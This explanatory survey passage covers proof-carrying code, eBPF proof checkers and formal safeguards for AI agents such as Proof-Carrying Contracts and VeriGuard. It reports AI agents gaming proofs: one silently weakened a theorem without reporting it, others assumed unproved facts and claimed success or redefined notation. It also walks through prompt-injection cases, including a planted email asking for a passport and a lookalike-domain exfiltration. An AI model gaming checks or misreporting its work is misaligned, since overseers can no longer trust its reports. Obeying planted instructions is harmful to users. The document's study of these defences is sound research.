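Later European research concentrated on resource limits. Gilmore and Prowse's *Proof-carrying Bytecode* (2005) attached proofs of these limits to compiled Java programs, so that a recipient could check them after downloading. This was part of Mobile Resource Guarantees, a three-year project that Momigliano and Shkaravska summarise. NIST, the US standards agency, listed proof-carrying code among the ways to protect a host from a mobile agent, along with signed code and fault isolation. It doesn't protect the agent from the host, so American Airlines' server, for example, could still read United's prices from the memory of an agent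 it was running.

The travel agency finishes its agent before sending it out, so a proof can cover everything the agent will ever do. A language-model agent's harness also has fixed code, but the agent's next action depends on the model's output and on text it hasn't read yet. Nobody has a practical way to turn "this model will never follow a planted instruction" into a formula and prove it. A Python script that the model writes could still carry a proof, because it is an ordinary program. The threat also differs, since the airline needs protection from a stranger's agent, whereas the user of an email assistant needs protection from an agent acting under the user's own account.

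### Types, foundations and access rights

Type annotations can sometimes replace a full logical proof. Typed assembly language attaches types to machine-level code, such as "this register holds the address of a pair of numbers". A simple checker goes through the instructions and confirms that each one is consistent with the types. It accepts a read of either number in the pair and rejects a read beyond them. The types are much more compact than a full proof, but they cover only properties that the type system can express.

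They also make automation easier, because a compiler for a type-safe language already has the information it needs. Necula calls a compiler that outputs code together with evidence of its safety a certifying compiler. The recipient checks each program and doesn't have to trust the compiler. CakeML, which VeriPhy uses, instead relies on one proof about the compiler that covers everything it compiles.

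The recipient still has to trust the policy's rules. Necula's system for Java had about 150 of them, including rules about how the computer stores lists and objects, and a mistake in any of them could let unsafe code through. Foundational proof-carrying code, which Andrew Appel and colleagues developed at Princeton, removes such rules from the trusted computing base. The producer must also prove the rules, starting from basic logic and a definition of what each machine instruction does, which takes more work. Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* lists theses from the project, including Juan Chen's 2004 thesis on a typed assembly language with a machine-checkable soundness proof. Necula acknowledges that his larger verifier is somewhat less trustworthy, but says it has handled very large programs.

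In 1999 Appel and Edward Felten applied the same division of labour to access control and called it proof-carrying authentication. Suppose a university server shows exam papers only to teachers. The registrar has signed a statement that each department may decide who its teachers are, and the physics department has signed a statement that Alice is one of its teachers. Alice's browser combines the two statements into a proof that she may see the exam papers. The server checks the signatures and the proof, so it does not have to search for the chain of delegation itself. Lujo Bauer's 2003 Princeton thesis develops this approach for the web.

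Such a proof shows that Alice is entitled to the page, but not why her software is requesting it. If she gave an AI agent access to the signed statements, planted text could make the agent request the exam papers with a valid proof, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

### Why it stayed in the laboratory

Proof-carrying code never became a common way to distribute software, mainly because producing the proofs was too hard. Someone had to find an invariant for every loop, and Necula expected the human effort to grow with the complexity of the policy. In the worst case, the size of the proofs also grows exponentially with the length of the program, although this didn't happen in the 1996 tests.

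Compilers could automatically produce proofs of type safety, but Java already provided type safety. Compiled Java code contains type declarations that make it easier to check, and the system performs the remaining checks as the program runs. Necula counts this as a simple form of proof-carrying code, so in that sense the idea spread. For many developers, a further gain in speed was probably not worth the effort of writing proofs.

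Coordination was also a problem. Necula noted in 1997 that people exchanging small programs across the web would all need checkers that used the same logic. Digital signatures were easier to produce than proofs, but a signature shows only who vouches for a program, not whether it is safe.

### Safe programs that Linux rejects

Linux now faces the problem that packet filters posed in 1996, on a much larger scale. eBPF, a descendant of the BSD Packet Filter, lets people load small programs into the kernel for networking, monitoring and security. Before a program runs, the kernel's eBPF verifier checks that it uses memory safely and always finishes.

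The eBPF verifier has not itself been proved correct. It grew from about 7,300 lines of code in 2019 to about 17,900 in 2023. An error in it can let an unsafe program run in the kernel, and Linux developers have largely discouraged letting ordinary users load eBPF programs.

The verifier also rejects many safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of one that uses an 800-byte buffer. The program writes some data at the start of the buffer, and the kernel returns the data's length, u. The program then writes at most 800 − u bytes, starting at position u. The second write can never go past byte 800, because u + (800 − u) = 800.

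The verifier mostly tracks a range of possible values for each quantity. It determines that u and 800 − u are each between 0 and 800. It doesn't record that one gets smaller as the other gets larger, so it adds the two upper limits, calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

Programmers then have to rewrite correct code until the verifier accepts it. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes such rejections to a gap between the programming language and the verifier. Even when a compiler chooses between two equivalent versions of the same code, the verifier may accept one and reject the other. A more precise analysis inside the kernel would be slower and add to the code that everybody has to trust.

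### BCF: a proof only where the kernel needs one

The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), from 2025, keeps the existing verifier and asks for a proof only when the verifier gets stuck. The kernel writes down two conditions. P describes what is known at that point in the program, and C is the safety condition it failed to establish. In the buffer example:

P: 0 ≤ u ≤ 800

C: u + (800 − u) ≤ 800

The kernel pauses and sends the formula "P and not C" to a program outside the kernel, where the solver cvc5 looks for a proof that the formula can't be true. Here, "not C" simplifies to 800 > 800, which is false. The solver returns this argument as an 852-byte proof with 33 steps, most of which deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The kernel checks the proof and continues its analysis.

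In a related system, Proof-Carrying BPF, the compiler finds the proofs in advance and stores them in the program file. Cai and colleagues report that such proofs have let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

This avoids much of what held back the original scheme. The kernel generates the question itself, so programmers don't have to write a specification or invariants. The missing facts are usually small pieces of arithmetic, which modern solvers are good at.

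### Thirteen bugs in a proof checker

With BCF, the kernel's security depends on a proof checker, about 5,000 lines of C that nobody had verified. While trying to formalise it, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong. For some kinds of step, including one used in the 33-step proof above, the checker accepted any stated conclusion without testing it. Other bugs made the kernel read or write memory out of bounds. Cai and colleagues used the bugs to forge proofs of false statements, which would let an unsafe program pass a safety check.

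Their replacement, Keel, accepts the same proof files. They first wrote it as a mathematical function in Lean and proved it sound by induction. The proof being checked starts by assuming "P and not C", and each accepted step adds a conclusion that follows from this assumption. If the last conclusion is "false", the assumption was impossible, so the program is safe at that point.

Linux can't run Lean code inside the kernel, so they also wrote a version in a small subset of C, about 6,600 lines long. They proved that this version accepts a proof only if the Lean version does, and that it has no memory errors and frees all the memory it allocates. It also finishes within time and memory limits proportional to the size of its input. Without those limits, a hostile user could stall the kernel with a small proof that takes very long to check.

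Cai and colleagues compared Keel with BCF's checker on eBPF programs from widely used networking and monitoring tools and on 1,891 separate proofs. Keel loaded the same program files as BCF's checker. It accepted every separate proof that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that BCF's checker refused, and it rejected the forged proofs. It was also 1.3 times as fast overall and twice as fast on the slowest 1.4% of proofs, so verification didn't make it slower in this case.

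Keel's guarantee still depends on the eBPF verifier, which builds the formula. If the verifier analyzes a program incorrectly and builds the wrong formula, Keel will check the proof correctly, but the proof won't show that the program is safe. The trusted computing base also includes the C compiler, the tool that prints the C code, and the team's descriptions of how C and the kernel's functions behave.

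### Code that agents write and exchange

Neither the packet filters nor Keel was tested with AI agents. Keel would still suit code written by an agent, because it is designed for cases where an attacker may have written the proof. If a coding agent wrote an eBPF program to diagnose a slow network, the kernel could check it as strictly as any other program. But the check covers only the kernel's safety, so a program could pass it and still copy network traffic that the user did not want the agent to read.

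Chlipala (2026), a former student of Necula's, makes a broader proposal in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*. AI agents would improve by acquiring modules of code from one another, even from competitors they distrust, and would run a proof checker on each module before installing it. Signatures wouldn't be enough, because a module's known author might be malicious, compromised or mistaken.

The proofs could establish functional correctness, which the seL4 team proved for its kernel and which usually takes the most work. They could also establish isolation, meaning that a module doesn't interfere with the rest of the system, or rule out leaks through timing and other side channels. Chlipala argues that proved code can run faster than sandboxed code, and that a sandbox can often only stop a misbehaving program partway through.

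Much of Chlipala's case rests on existing prototypes, but the marketplace of agents is speculation, and the essay includes no experiment. Chlipala also warns that a proof of the wrong property creates a false sense of security. In the essay's example of a compromised package, a new maintainer took over event-stream, a popular JavaScript library, and added malicious code that took effect only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin. A proof of memory safety, the property that most early work on proof-carrying code established, wouldn't have stopped the attack, because JavaScript is already memory-safe. The recipients would have needed a stricter rule, such as "this library never opens a network connection", and somebody would have had to think of it beforehand.

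Language models can now write some of the proofs, which eases the oldest obstacle to proof-carrying code, the difficulty of producing them. Another approach requires a proof for each tool call instead of for the agent's code.

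## Proof-Carrying Contracts: a proof with every tool call

It may be possible to prove that booking one particular hotel room won't exceed a client's budget, even though a proof covering everything a language-model agent might do is infeasible. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system designed around this difference, in which the agent attaches a formal proof to each tool call and software outside the agent checks the proof before making the call. As in Necula and Lee's scheme, the trusted side only checks proofs that the untrusted side finds.

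The design is for two kinds of user. One is a person whose own assistant might make mistakes or follow planted instructions. The other is a client who hires another company's agent, can't inspect it, and has reason to suspect it favours its owner.

### A contract for a family trip

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The two sides sign a contract written in a formal language. In plain words, it has these terms:

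- The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- It may send the passport only to the designated consulate.
- The agency earns €300 once all three nights have confirmed bookings and the consulate has granted the visa.
- The family gets the €300 back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

The agency's agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the €300 and carries out the tool calls. The agent can act only through the Airlock. It can ask the Airlock to send the passport, but it never receives the passport's contents. Anyone may host the Airlock. Before signing, both sides confirm that the host is running the published version by using remote attestation, in which the computer's hardware certifies which software is running.

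No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so the two sides agree beforehand on a language model and a prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews, and they accept the ratings as final. The Airlock records each rating, so asking again about the same hotel with the same evidence returns the same number.

### What each call must prove

The proofs use four definitions:

- **State.** A state *s* records everything that matters to the contract, such as the money committed, the ratings, the bookings and who has received the passport.
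- **View.** View(*s*) is the part of the state that the agent may see.
- **Constraint.** C(*s*) means that the state obeys the contract's rules. Here, the money committed is at most €2,000, every booked hotel has a rating of at least 7, and only the consulate has received the passport.
- **Tool model.** D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that a call with input *i*, starting in state *s*, might pass through or end in state *s*′. The model includes outside changes during the call, such as new mail. It may list outcomes that never happen, but it must not omit any that can.

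Suppose the agent has the view *v* and requests a call with input *i*. It must prove this statement, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the obligation:

for every active *s*: if View(*s*) = *v* and C(*s*), then [∃*s*′: D(*i*, *s*, *s*′)] and [∀*s*′: D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ C(*s*′)]

A state is active if the contract has started and not yet ended. The agent considers every active state that obeys the contract and matches what it can see. For each one, it proves that the model allows the call, and that every state the call may lead to also obeys the contract.

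For example, suppose the agent wants to book a room at the Hotel Aurora for €900. It has spent nothing so far, and the hotel has a rating of 8. In the model of the booking tool, the records either stay as they were or gain a €900 booking. Unchanged records still obey the contract. Records with the new booking do too, because 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7.

The proof has to cover every matching state because the agent's view doesn't show which one is real. If the view hid the amount already committed, a state with €1,500 committed would also match, and a €900 booking would exceed the budget in that state. The agent couldn't then find a proof for the booking, even if the family had spent nothing.

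The requirement that the model allow the call rules out proofs that hold only because there are no outcomes to check. For example, the model of `settle`, the tool that pays the agency, describes only payments that start after the agent has reached the goal. While the visa is pending, the model has no outcomes for `settle`, so the statement "every outcome obeys the contract" is trivially true, and on its own it would let the agent collect its €300 early. Requiring at least one outcome makes the obligation false, so the Airlock refuses the call. A designer can add a condition to any tool in this way, by removing from its model the starting states in which it shouldn't run.

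The Airlock writes the obligation itself and never accepts the agent's version, because an agent could otherwise redefine a symbol to make the obligation trivially true and then submit a valid proof of it. Ciliberto and colleagues cite agents that exploited notation changes this way in a system for submitting proofs in Lean, the proof assistant that Tether and Cedar also use.

### While the agent looks for a proof

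Finding a proof takes time. Before the call runs, new mail may have arrived, a price may have changed or a bill may have grown, so a proof about the state the agent last saw might no longer apply.

The Airlock therefore performs a series of control steps while it waits. In each step it reads the state and either does nothing for a short period, corrects a problem or ends the contract. The agent chooses a number *n* and proves the obligation for every state that up to *n* control steps could lead to, which is possible because control steps also have a model. The Airlock accepts each proof for one call only, and makes that call only if at most *n* control steps and no other tool calls have run since the agent viewed the state.

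Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate control steps with an agent that runs jobs on rented computers within a budget B. Let *b* be the bill so far, *r* the highest rate at which the running jobs can add to it, and *h* the time needed to stop them. The contract requires

b + rh ≤ B

The term *rh* sets aside enough money to stop the jobs, much as the car in ModelPlex keeps enough distance to brake.

Suppose the budget is €100, the bill is €80, the running job costs €1 a minute, and stopping a job takes two minutes. The agent wants to start a second job at the same price. If it allows up to five one-minute control steps before the job starts, the bill will be at most €85 at that point. Stopping both jobs would add at most €4, for a total of €89, so the agent can prove the call safe. If it allows up to 20 steps, the job could start when the bill is €97. Stopping both jobs could then bring the total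 to €101, so no valid proof exists. A longer allowance gives the agent more time, but makes the claim that the call is safe harder to prove and sometimes false.

Because no other call may run in between, the Airlock also prevents three simultaneous transfers from together exceeding a cap. Each payment needs a proof based on records that already include the previous payment.

### The agency's agent at work

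Ciliberto and colleagues describe an illustrative session with an agent that tries to serve the agency's interests. The table leaves out the bookings for the second and third nights:

| The agent's request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for €260 | Refused | The Belvedere has no recorded rating |
| Rate the Belvedere | 5 | |
| Rate the Belvedere again | 5 | The Airlock returns the recorded rating |
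| Rate the Aurora | 8 | |
| Book the Aurora for €900 | Accepted | The rating and the budget are both fine |
| Download the latest emails | Accepted | One email contains a planted instruction to send the passport to a stranger |
| Send the passport to the stranger | Refused | The stranger is not an approved recipient |
| Collect the €300 | Refused | The visa is still pending |
| Collect the €300 after the visa is granted | Accepted | The goal is complete |

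The Airlock refuses the bad requests without detecting the agency's motive or the prompt injection, because the statements the agent would have to prove are false. The family can't withhold the €300 either, because the Airlock pays as soon as it accepts a proof that the work is complete.

The contract limits the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. If the Belvedere had scored 7, the agent could have booked it for the commission and ignored a better hotel at the same price. The formal goal also requires only a booking for each night, so hotels in three different cities would satisfy it.

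### Could ordinary rules do the same?

A policy engine such as Dogwood could probably have made the same decisions in this session. Once someone has worked out the obligation for a booking, the engine only has to check that the money already committed plus the new amount is at most €2,000 and that the rating is at least 7. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that a policy engine can enforce a rule like this after someone has derived it.

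They argue that such rules are hard to derive and that people tend to make them too strict or too loose. Suppose the family's policy caps each night at €600. This protects the budget, since three nights cost at most €1,800. But it also rules out a first night at €900 followed by two at €500, even though the €1,900 total is within the budget. With Proof-Carrying Contracts, the family states only the overall limit, and the agent proves that each booking respects it.

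Ciliberto and colleagues also prove that the obligation is the least restrictive safe test. If another test uses the same view and tool models and never accepts a call that could break the contract, then every call it accepts also satisfies the obligation. For some complicated contracts, no program can decide in every case whether the obligation is true. To stay safe, a policy engine must then refuse some harmless calls, and so must a shield, which computes the safe actions itself. The Airlock can still accept such a call if the agent finds a proof for it. The travel contract is too simple to demonstrate this advantage.

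### From records to real money

All these proofs are about the Airlock's records. They protect the family only if the records match what happens to its money.

For payments, the Airlock first records the amount and then asks a payment provider for a single-use card with that limit. For every payment, this gives

amount charged ≤ card limit ≤ amount recorded

The total charged across all payments is at most the total recorded, which the contract keeps at or below €2,000. If the Airlock recorded a payment only when the receipt arrived, the recorded total would leave out any card the hotel hadn't charged yet, and the agent could commit the same money twice.

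This argument holds only if the Airlock alone can request cards, it never deletes or lowers an entry, and the provider refuses charges above the limit. If the provider tolerates a 5% overrun, the Airlock has to record €945 for a €900 card. The protection continues after the contract ends because the recorded amounts already cover any late charges.

Bookings are harder because the hotel can cancel later. If it does, the record "the hotel confirmed this room" stays true, but "the hotel is holding this room" becomes false. A digital signature shows who sent the confirmation, but not whether the hotel will honor it. So when the Airlock releases the €300, the family is relying on the hotel's claim that it has rooms.

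To avoid repeating this work for every contract, Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules. A payment module, for example, would contain the payment tool, its model, and a proof that its records cover all charges. Developers can combine modules if running one module causes no changes that another module's model leaves out. A hotel might charge an earlier card while the agent is booking the next room, so the payment module must allow for charges at any time.

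### The assumptions and who answers for them

The main theorem says that the contract's constraints hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it submits. Like Tether's invariants, it works by induction. The contract starts in a state that obeys the constraints, and every accepted call and every control step keeps it in such states. A further result extends this from the records to the world. Together they need seven assumptions:

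| Assumption | What must be true | Who or what supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | The checker's design, or several independent checkers that must all agree |
| Complete tool models | The models include every state a call can really lead to | The tools' developers and the services they use |
| Safe start and control | The contract starts in a state that obeys the constraints, and control steps preserve them | A certificate that the Airlock checks before the start |
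| Correct execution | The Airlock follows its published procedure | The Airlock's provider, with remote attestation |
| Faithful records | The records keep describing the world correctly | The tools' developers, the payment provider and the hotel |
| The right contract | Obeying the constraints gives the protection that people meant | The family and the agency |
| Isolation | The agent affects the system only through the Airlock | The Airlock's provider |

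The allocation can vary from one contract to another. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record whether they have proved each condition, a named party has taken responsibility for it, a measure such as monitoring reduces the risk, or they have accepted the risk. Taking responsibility for a condition isn't evidence that it will hold. If the payment provider promises to respect card limits and then doesn't, the family may be owed compensation, but it will still have gone over budget.

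None of the assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent, but isolating it requires a lot from the surrounding system. If the agency's agent also had the family's banking password, it could spend money without any proof, and the Airlock's records would no longer match the account. Even with isolation, if the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives every email the agent reads. The family would have to accept the company as a recipient or require a model that runs under the family's control.

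The control assumption also limits what a contract can guarantee. The Airlock must be able to keep every constraint true using only its own control steps. It can't ensure that "the airline never cancels the flight", so a contract with this rule would fail the check before the start. The contract has to allow for a cancellation instead and define what happens next.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the family gets its trip. The agent could obey the contract on every call, book two nights at €900 each, and then find no suitable room for the remaining €200. The family would get its €300 back after 30 days but would have committed €1,800 to a trip one night short. A deadline guarantees only that the Airlock will start the payment or refund in time, not that the bank will complete it.

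### What nobody has measured

Ciliberto and colleagues wrote their definitions and theorems in Lean, which checked the proofs, and they published the code. This is good evidence that the guarantee follows from the assumptions, but it can't show that a particular payment provider respects its limits or that a particular sandbox has no gaps.

The paper reports no trial with working agents, so it doesn't measure how much work it takes to find the proofs. Many would be short. Those in the travel contract involve simple arithmetic and list lookups, which Lean can largely automate. Language models can also write formal proofs now, so an agent could pass a harder one to a specialised model. But no method can settle every obligation, and a proof is useless if it arrives after its allotted control steps have run out.

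LACUNA's results suggest that this burden could matter. Small models often failed to produce code that its compiler accepted, and passing a type-checker is usually easier than writing a full proof.

Ciliberto and colleagues say a useful trial would measure how long agents take to find proofs, how many requests expire, and what the whole system costs compared with other safeguards. It would also report how many tasks the agents complete, because a system could avoid breaking any contract by refusing every call.

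### "Proof" as a record of approval

Several other proposals attach a "proof" to an agent's actions but use the word differently. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026), a proof is structured evidence about what an agent did and who allowed it.

Wang's starting point is that companies run agents in many kinds of software. Publishing a document might be a shell command in one product and a tool call in another, which makes it hard to apply the same approval process to both. Wang's system creates one kind of record for all of them, at five checkpoints:

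1. Decide whether the action may go ahead, needs a simulation or human approval first, or must be blocked.
2. Open a record for the action.
3. Write down what the agent was assuming.
4. Wait for approval, if the action needs it.
5. Record the outcome.

The record also includes whether the destination is public, whether the agent used a company or personal account, and whether the approval step could have stopped the action. The last item matters because some products report an action only after it has happened.

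For the €900 booking, such a record could help in a dispute by establishing that the family approved it, which account paid, and whether anyone has altered the record since. But it contains no proof that every possible outcome of the booking stays within €2,000. The record would be just as complete if the family had approved a booking that exceeded the budget.

Wang tested the system on 96 cases, made by running 24 templates in four kinds of software. It chose the intended response in every case, compared with 58.3% for fixed rules and 37.5% for a simple risk score. Wang has not released the cases or the exact thresholds, and notes that a perfect score means only that the system's decisions match the categories the benchmark was designed to test. The software supplied 51.6% of the expected evidence from the stages of each action, partly because some of the software could report only after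 the action.

### Cryptographic certificates

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes a short cryptographic proof that an action satisfies a formal policy. The recipient can check it quickly without trusting the agent or repeating its calculations, and the agent can keep some of the data secret.

The method turns the policy into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false:

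- "*x* equals *y*" becomes (*x* − *y*)², which is zero only if the two are equal.
- "And" becomes addition, because a sum of numbers that can't be negative is zero only if all of them are zero.
- "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is zero.

Suppose an agent may send a document only to recipient 3 or recipient 7, and may send exactly one copy. With *r* for the recipient and *c* for the number of copies, the policy becomes

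(r − 3)² × (r − 7)² + (c − 1)²

Sending one copy to recipient 7 gives 0, so the action is allowed. Sending one copy to recipient 5 gives 4 × 4 + 0 = 16, so that action is not allowed.

The same approach covers calculations with several steps. To show that 2² = 4, the agent supplies a table with the steps 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4. Each step after the first points to the one it builds on, and the arithmetic checks every link. A table with only the correct answer would fail because it lacks the steps that justify the answer.

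Existing cryptographic systems can then produce a short proof that some data exists for which the result is zero. An agent could use this to show that a payment leaves enough money in a company's account without revealing the balance. But the proof only establishes that a suitable balance exists, so the agent could make one up unless the policy ties the hidden number to something the agent can't forge, such as a statement signed by the bank.

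The recipient also has a very small chance of accepting a false certificate. Even a valid certificate doesn't show that the policy was sensible or that the software translating it into arithmetic was correct. Gabbay has not yet built a full implementation, and the work needed to produce certificates for realistic policies has not been measured.

### Meijer's checkable programs

Erik Meijer, a programming-language designer, wants agents to submit a whole program for checking before they act. His *Guardians of the Agents* gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of her emails. The model writes a short program that fetches the emails, summarises them and returns the summary. It does this before it reads any email, so text planted in an email can't add a step to the program.

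An attacker can still influence the program in other ways, such as by hiding an instruction in the email-fetching tool's description to send a copy of every summary to an outside address. The model might then include that step in the program. A policy therefore forbids sending data from fetched emails to anyone outside the company. Standard program-analysis software can detect such a data flow and reject the program before it fetches anything.

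Meijer also shows how easy it is to leave something out of a specification. A user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the agent writes a program that deletes every file ending in `.txt`. If the specification requires only that the two files be gone afterwards, this program satisfies it. The specification must also require all other files to stay unchanged for the program to fail the check.

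Meijer returned to the idea in a 2026 talk, after Claude Code blanked one of his source files. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a written version of the talk, includes a small example in Lean. A program in this example can read a file, delete a file or finish with an answer. The rules for proving that a program deletes nothing are:

- Finishing is safe.
- Reading a file is safe if the rest of the program is safe for every possible content of the file.

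No rule covers deletion, so a program that might delete a file has no proof. A program that reads a file and reports its length has a proof, which holds whatever text the file contains. The proof shows only that the program has no deletion step. The program could still read the wrong file or reveal its contents, and the software that runs it could have a bug that deletes files.

The agent doesn't always have to find and supply the proof. In *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026), automatic solvers check the agent's plan against a company's formal business rules. This works only for rules the solvers can handle.

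Checking a whole program can rule out a bad combination of steps before any of them runs. The Airlock checks each call separately, so the travel agent could book two expensive nights before finding that it can't afford the third. But the travel agent can change its plans after every reply, while a program has to plan for whatever the hotels might answer. Meijer expects models to reason better when they write programs, but acknowledges that nobody has formally measured the effect. The closest evidence comes from TACIT's tests, where writing programs made little difference either way.

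## Who writes the specifications, and where verified systems still fail

In the family's travel contract, somebody had to write the €2,000 limit, the agent had to prove that each call stayed within it, and the Airlock's developers had to make its records match what the card company charged. Every verified system similarly involves writing rules, proving that the software follows them, and connecting the proofs to the real system. Language models have made the proving much easier, but most known failures of verified systems come from the rules or from the connection to the real system.

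### Proofs written by language models

The main seL4 proof took 11 person-years, and early language models were little help with such proofs. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-3.5 produced 520 errors on 579 theorems from Verdi, a framework for verified distributed systems.

Models from 2026 do far better. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that one stage of the CertiCoq compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Human experts had spent several months on the proof for a closely related stage, and the model used their proof as a template. The model produced 7,783 lines over about 96 hours, compared with 5,294 in the human proof.

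Paraskevopoulou planned the work, explained some of the reasoning in plain language and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the proof apart from correcting two commands near the end of one file. The 96 hours don't measure the human effort, because Paraskevopoulou supervised intermittently and kept no log. The template also mattered, since the model had stalled and kept repeating failed attempts when it first tried to finish an abandoned partial proof. Unlike the human proof, the model's proof doesn't cover programs that run forever.

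*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system that uses Claude Code to write proofs without human involvement. Aria gives Claude Code a lemma (a smaller theorem used in proving larger ones) with its proof deleted. Claude Code writes a new proof, and a proof checker either accepts it or returns the error. Claude Code can retry up to 30 times.

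The main target was Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs whose parts run simultaneously and share memory. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules, 79.2% of them on the first attempt. This took about 380 hours of model time, and people did nothing except start the run. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas about parts of Rust's standard library and all 318 lemmas in a collection of which earlier systems had proved about one in eight.

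The original proofs are public, so the model may have learned from them in training. Kan and colleagues blocked access to the internet and to old versions of the files, and they report that the new proofs differ from the originals except in trivial cases. Aria also proved all 72 lemmas they gave it that nobody had yet proved in Lean. This is better evidence that it wasn't repeating proofs from its training, although Iris already had similar proofs in another language.

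In the three larger collections, people had already written the definitions and the exact statement of every lemma, so Aria didn't have to choose useful intermediate lemmas, which is often a large part of verification. The system in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) wrote the internal specifications as well as the proofs for curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses, in 11.4 hours for $466.99. It started from a trusted library of definitions and given contracts, which state what the code must do.

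A failed proof can reveal a bug. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes an agent that could not complete one branch of a proof about hashing code because the code had a bug. If a call started partway through a 64-bit block, it overwrote bytes it had just produced. The agent drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. The library's developers had independently found the same bug by testing.

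### Proving an easier statement

A proof checker will accept a correct proof of an easier statement than the one intended. Paraskevopoulou's model had to prove that if the original program runs out of a fixed allowance of steps, the compiled program does too, with an allowance at least as large. Compiled programs can take fewer steps, so the proof didn't work. The model removed the requirement about the allowance's size from the theorem, used zero as the compiled program's allowance, and continued without reporting the change. Paraskevopoulou discovered the change later, while working on the top-level theorem.

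*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes similar behaviour. Agents built on GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 wrote security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. When one agent could not prove some of the required facts, it inserted a command that made the prover assume them, and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded code from the proof in many places. An automatic ban on exclusions would not work, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

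Kan and colleagues therefore check more than the proof. Aria rejects any edit that adds an unproved assumption and confirms that every target lemma is still present and unchanged. The Airlock similarly writes each obligation itself. These defences work only if someone other than the prover has already decided what to prove.

### Language models as authors of specifications

A specification can be wrong by allowing too much. In Meijer's file example, the weak specification accepted a program that deleted every text file when the user had named only two.

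Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested six models on 164 small programming problems. A language model first tried to prove that each specification accepted known correct answers, about 756 per problem. It then looked for wrong answers that the specification also accepted, among ten per problem that the researchers had generated by altering the correct program.

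The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28.05% of the problems, and the others passed on 1.22% to 15.24%. Experts also wrote a specification for every problem, but only 30.49% of these passed the first part of the test with the same model as the prover. A weak prover therefore probably caused many of the failures, so the low scores are weak evidence of how many specifications were wrong.

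The clearest failure was that 22% of even the best model's specifications contained errors that stopped them from compiling. Every generated specification that accepted all the correct answers also passed the test of rejecting wrong ones. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and Aria's results suggest that newer ones would write and prove such statements much more reliably. However, each problem came with a clear description and a working program, and a company deciding what its agent may do usually has neither.

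### VeriGuard: rules and guard from the same model

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply generated specifications to agents. A user describes a security rule in plain language, and VeriGuard prepares a guard before the agent starts work:

1. A language model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, and a list of constraints that the function must satisfy.
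2. A model looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible interpretation.
3. A model writes tests and revises the function until it passes them.
4. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints. If the proof fails, the model revises its work.

While the agent runs, a language model reads what the agent is about to do and extracts the function's inputs, such as the recipients of an email. The function then makes the decision.

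Miculicich and colleagues compared VeriGuard with a simpler guard, a language model that judges each action directly. The table shows averages over four kinds of attack:

| Agent's model | Attack success without a guard | Attack success with either guard | Tasks completed with the simpler guard | Tasks completed with VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 0% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
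| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 0% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 0% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard's advantage is in completed tasks, and formal verification may contribute little to it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 44.6% of tasks when VeriGuard only halted the forbidden tool call, and 63.3% when it also reported the broken rule to the agent and let it make a new plan. In the paper's step-by-step breakdown, attack success reached zero before the formal verification step, so the experiment doesn't show that verification stopped any attacks.

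### A correct proof that protects the wrong thing

Suppose a company whose addresses end in @example.com asks for the rule "the agent may email only our own staff". The model writes a function that allows any address ending in "example.com". It also writes the constraint "deny every address that does not end in example.com". The verifier proves that the function satisfies the constraint for every possible address.

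An attacker then registers notexample.com and plants an instruction for the agent to send a file to eve@notexample.com. The function allows the email because the address ends in "example.com". The proof is correct, but the function and the constraint contain the same mistake because the same model misread the rule in both. Tests written by that model could easily repeat the mistake. Someone has to compare the constraint with what the company wanted, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that VeriGuard's guarantee depends on the user doing this.

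Even with a perfect constraint, the system can fail at the extraction step. If the model that reads the agent's request misses an address in the "copy to" field, the proved function decides from an incomplete list of addresses.

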